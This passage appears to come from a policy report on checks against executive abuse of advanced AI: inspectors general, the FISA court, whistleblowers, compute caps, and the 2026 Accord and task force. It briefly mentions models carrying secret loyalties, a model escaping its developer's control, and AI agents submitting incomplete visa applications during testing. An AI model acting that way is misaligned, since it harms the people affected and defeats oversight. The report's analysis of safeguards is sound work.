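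The bill would therefore let Congress see export licences more reliably than it could stop them.

### Inspectors general and the privacy board

On 24 January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Defense Department's, by email. Inspectors general audit departments from within and report their findings to Congress. A law that Congress had tightened in 2022 required 30 days' notice to Congress and a detailed reason for each dismissal, and Trump gave neither.

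The safeguard failed even after eight of the dismissed inspectors general sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes held that the dismissals had broken the law, but she declined to reinstate the inspectors because Trump could give notice and dismiss them again 30 days later.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism programmes, lost its quorum in January 2025 when Trump dismissed its three Democratic members. With only one member left, the board could not start new investigations or issue reports. Two of the dismissed members won in a district court that May, but an appeals court put the ruling on hold. A quorum rule would restrain a body with power over chips by stopping it from acting, but a watchdog has to act to restrain the government, so the same rule meant this board could not do its job.

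### What a secret court can see

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court is the nearest American model for a court that would review classified decisions about AI. Its judges have life tenure, but they usually hear only the government's side. From 1979 to 2012 they refused 11 of more than 33,900 applications, or about 0.03 per cent.

That figure makes the court look more passive than it is. Its presiding judge told the Senate that the court's review led to substantial changes in about 24 per cent of applications over three months of 2013. Officials also have reason not to submit applications they expect the court to reject.

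The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court is a much weaker safeguard when officials mislead it. In December 2019 Michael Horowitz, the Justice Department's inspector general, found 17 significant errors or omissions in the applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's 2016 campaign. The judges had approved all four applications and had no way to discover what the FBI had left out, whereas Horowitz could read the files and interview the agents.

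A court opinion released in 2023 described more than 278,000 improper FBI searches of a foreign intelligence database. One batch covered over 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The FBI tightened its rules, and later reviews found far fewer violations. But the court learned of the searches because executive officials had audited them and reported the results. In May 2025 the New York Times reported that the FBI had closed the internal office that checked its compliance.

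A secret court for AI licences would have similar trouble if it heard only from the officials who wanted to block a model. The developer should be able to answer them, and the court should have its own technical staff. When the court reviews the government's use of AI, there may be no company to argue the other side, so it would need a permanent opposing lawyer with access to the same systems.

### Whistleblowers

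In 2019 an intelligence officer filed a complaint that Trump had pressed Ukraine to investigate Joe Biden. The intelligence agencies' inspector general, Michael Atkinson, judged the complaint credible and urgent. The acting director of national intelligence at first withheld it from Congress, but Atkinson told the congressional intelligence committees that it existed. The complaint led to Trump's first impeachment. The Senate acquitted Trump, and he fired Atkinson in April 2020.

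The complaint reached Congress because the officer, the inspector general and a committee chairman from the other party each did their jobs in turn. Most other federal employees would take such a complaint to the Office of Special Counsel, and the Merit Systems Protection Board can order a remedy if their managers retaliate. In February 2025 Trump dismissed the heads of both. The special counsel dropped his lawsuit over the dismissal a month later, and for about six months of that year the board had too few members to decide appeals.

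AI could make whistleblowing rarer by leaving fewer people who know anything. If *N* people know about an abuse and each independently has a probability *w* of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is:

1 − (1 − *w*)<sup>*N*</sup>

If each informed employee has a 2 per cent chance of blowing the whistle, a project with 100 informed employees has an 87 per cent chance of producing a whistleblower. With ten employees and a large AI workforce, the chance falls to 18 per cent. Colleagues influence one another, so the exact figures are unreliable, but a leader could greatly reduce the chance of exposure by replacing employees with AI, without threatening anyone.

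Davidson and colleagues propose that AI systems alert independent outsiders when someone asks for help with a coup. They also want AI companies to log how their models are used and have several people review the logs. An executive that controlled the model could remove the alert, so the people who check the model's training would have to be outside the executive's control.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, prohibits large AI developers from retaliating against certain employees who report catastrophic risks. The law's definition of these risks covers dangers such as help with biological weapons or a model that escapes its developer's control, so it might not protect an engineer who reported that a model had learned to favour the president's party.

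### AI for Congress, courts and states

Many of these safeguards depend on someone outside the executive understanding what it is doing. Davidson and colleagues recommend that legislators from several parties, auditors and other trusted people get the same access to a powerful model as the head of state and the developer's executives. They would prefer to give the public access to strategy and persuasion capabilities too. They also recommend that cyber capabilities go first to the people who defend critical systems, and that several government bodies supervise military capabilities.

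Access to the model is of little use without enough chips to run it. A thousand H100s would cost $17.5 million a year at the rate assumed earlier of $2 an hour per chip. On the report's other assumptions, they could run between 3,400 and 34,000 copies of a model, which should be enough to read every bill, contract and executive order. The main obstacle is political, since Congress once spent roughly as much each year on its Office of Technology Assessment, which advised it on science until a new Republican majority closed it in 1995.

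With a thousand chips, Congress would still have far less computing power than the executive, whose planned Solstice machine alone would have about 250 times as much. Congress could check the president's legal arguments with a small cluster, but it could not expect to match his cyber defences. It would also need to own the chips and hold a copy of the model. If it rented the chips, the executive could put pressure on the cloud company or place a priority order for the same machines.

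Courts need their own access to AI, because a judge who relied on a system supplied by the Justice Department would be relying on a party to the case. States have begun to acquire their own compute. New York's Empire AI gives researchers a shared cluster, and California's SB 53 set up a group to plan a public cluster called CalCompute. The federal government can't order state officials to run its programmes, so a governor could refuse to lend a state cluster to the president. Both clusters are far too small to offset federal power, but they could preserve access to capable AI for people the president cannot dismiss.

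### A cap on the executive's share

Congress could also limit the share of the country's AI compute that the executive may own, rent or requisition. If the cap is a fraction *s*, the executive can have at most *s* ÷ (1 − *s*) times as much compute as everyone else in the country combined. A 5 per cent cap would limit the executive to one nineteenth of what everyone else has, which would rule out a monopoly.

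A five per cent cap would not rule out an AI workforce. Five per cent of the roughly 14 million H100-equivalents in the United States is 700,000, enough to run between 2.4 million and 24 million copies of a model on the earlier assumptions. Even 2.4 million copies would work more hours than the whole civil service. To stop a president from matching the civil service's hours with AI, the cap would have to be between about 0.1 and 1.3 per cent, which Solstice alone would exceed.

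No country seems to have adopted such a cap. The American Constitution has an older rule with a similar purpose, which forbids Congress to fund the army for more than two years at a time. Congress could likewise fund the executive's clusters for two years and require a new vote to keep them running. A president might get round this limit by taking money from other programs. After Congress refused the money Trump wanted for a border wall, he used an emergency declaration to take $3.6 billion from military construction projects.

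### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

American oversight of frontier AI relies heavily on arrangements that Congress never enacted. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the administration's new name for AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page document in which each company makes four commitments: internal controls on its models, an internal team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the team and the auditor.

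The Accord is voluntary and says only that turning its commitments into law may make sense "over time". Trump called it "morally binding" (MeriTalk, 2026). It might make companies more careful, and an independent auditor might notice a secret loyalty in a model. But its commitments concern how companies control their models and place no comparable duty on the government, so the Accord would do little to stop an executive from abusing AI.

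Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal policy, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Hindustan Times, citing a charter known from press reports, lists three vice chairs: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Pete Hegseth are members. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, take part from outside the government.

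The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its findings are due within 120 days, around 1 February 2027. The reported members include nobody from Congress or the courts, and Trump can dismiss every official among them except the vice president. After *Slaughter*, the president can dismiss even the chairman of the FTC at will.

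Clayton says the public wants the government to be "the cop on the beat". The Force is considering a legal duty for developers to report security breaches and other incidents. It has good reason to do so, since Anthropic's AI agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during testing, according to MeriTalk. Clayton said the government "immediately told Anthropic" to help the affected organisations fix their systems. The instruction was sensible, but it shows how much the executive can direct a developer without a published rule.

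Critics in Congress object that a task force can't replace enforceable law. Representative Lori Trahan said the Force lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress, and Representative Josh Gottheimer questioned whether it would produce real protections or publicity. A task force is a normal way to coordinate departments, and its report will cover civil liberties, but it is not an independent check on the president.

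### What the new Congress proposes

Democrats won both houses in November 2026. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) counts 256 Democrats to 169 Republicans in the House and 55 to 44 in the Senate, with a few seats not included. Even if every Democrat voted to override a veto, they would need 34 Republicans in the House and 12 in the Senate. They would need five Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, which lets a minority block most bills with fewer than 60 votes.

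National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* describes several of their plans. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Commerce Committee, wants enforceable federal safety standards, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports. Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make developers liable for harm an AI system causes by doing something that would be unlawful for a person. House Democratic committee leaders have asked five developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours. MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari wants a pause on advanced AI development, and that Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed wants an independent technical agency with powers like those of the Food and Drug Administration.

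Most of these proposals would restrain companies, and some would give the executive more power over them. El-Sayed's agency could enforce rules, so under *Slaughter* the president could probably dismiss its leaders even if Congress declared it independent. If Congress were worried about this president, it might want to give the agency fewer powers, or delay some of them until Congress had built other checks.

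Trahan's liability bill and the 48-hour reports do better on this test. Private plaintiffs can sue without the president's permission, and incident reports sent straight to Congress bypass the executive. State laws share this advantage. Illinois now requires safety audits, and California has created a process for validating AI auditors. In December 2025 Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but National Law Review expects the election to make a federal law overriding them far less likely.

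Congress can investigate without passing a new law. WilmerHale expects committees to ask how the Commerce Department decided on chip exports, whether politics or industry pressure played a part, and how independent CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, still is. Officials can resist for a long time. The House subpoenaed Donald McGahn, Trump's former White House counsel, in April 2019, but he did not testify until June 2021, after Trump had left office. Companies usually comply sooner, so a committee that wanted to know how much compute the executive was using might do better to ask cloud companies for their billing records, although the executive could object that some of the records were classified.

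### Safeguards that fail together

Several safeguards offer much less protection if one decision can disable them all. Suppose five watchdogs each have a 20 per cent chance of failing. If they fail independently, the chance that all five fail is 0.2<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.03 per cent. But if there is a 10 per cent chance that the president dismisses all five, the chance that they all fail is at least 10 per cent.

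A president can weaken inspectors general, regulatory commissions, the privacy board and the agencies that protect whistleblowers by removing the people who serve in them. In early 2025, Trump removed people from each of these groups within about two months. Dividing the powers over compute among four departments would add another safeguard with the same weakness.

The surveillance court relies on the FBI for information, and Congress learns about secret programmes mainly from officials, inspectors and whistleblowers. If nobody inside reports an abuse, judges and legislators may not know to use the powers they still have.

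Courts and private companies can also fail together as checks on a president. Courts can rule only when someone sues, and a president who controls licences, contracts and chip supplies can discourage companies from suing, as the 15 per cent deal with Nvidia and AMD suggests. Congress's powers to end an emergency and to block a chip export both fail when a third of either house supports the president.

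The better combinations of safeguards rely on people who owe their positions to different voters or institutions. A state attorney general can sue when a company is afraid to. A cloud company can report the government's use of compute to Congress, and Congress can check the report with its own staff and AI. If the executive's powers over compute also expire unless Congress renews them, the president needs majorities in both houses to keep them. A president whose party held Congress and most states might still defeat these safeguards, but he would need the help of many people he could not dismiss.

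| Safeguard | Abuse it blocks | Whose cooperation it needs | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow law with deadlines and written reasons | Pretexts and endless delay | Someone able to sue, and a court | Stopped emergency tariffs; did not make Trump enforce the TikTok ban |
| Expiry date | Permanent emergency powers | A house willing to let the power lapse | Congress has renewed the Defense Production Act at least 53 times |
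| Division among agencies | One office using every power at once | Agency heads whom the president can dismiss | Weak since *Slaughter* |
| Independent regulator | Partisan licensing | Courts that uphold its independence | Lost for the FTC; survives for the Federal Reserve |
| Courts | Unlawful seizure or retaliation | A willing plaintiff and an executive that obeys | Several wins, after anything from weeks to more than a year |
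| Congressional disapproval | Abuse of emergencies and export licences | Two-thirds of both houses after a veto | Failed on the border emergency; has never blocked an arms sale |
| Prior approval by Congress | Long emergencies without consent | A majority to refuse the president | Not yet law for most emergencies |
| Inspectors general and privacy board | Hidden misuse inside departments | A president who leaves them in office | Exposed errors in 2019; mass dismissals in 2025 |
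| Secret court | Unjustified secret orders | Truthful officials | Refused 0.03 per cent of applications up to 2012, but changed many others |
| Whistleblowers | Abuses known only to insiders | Someone independent to receive the report | Worked in 2019; protection agencies disrupted in 2025 |
| AI and chips for other branches | Exclusive access | Developers, and Congress to pay | Small state projects; largely untested |
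| Cap on the executive's compute | A government monopoly | Congress, and cloud companies that report honestly | Untested |
| Accord and Super Intelligence Force | Careless development by companies | The companies and the president | Too new to judge; no independent check on the president |
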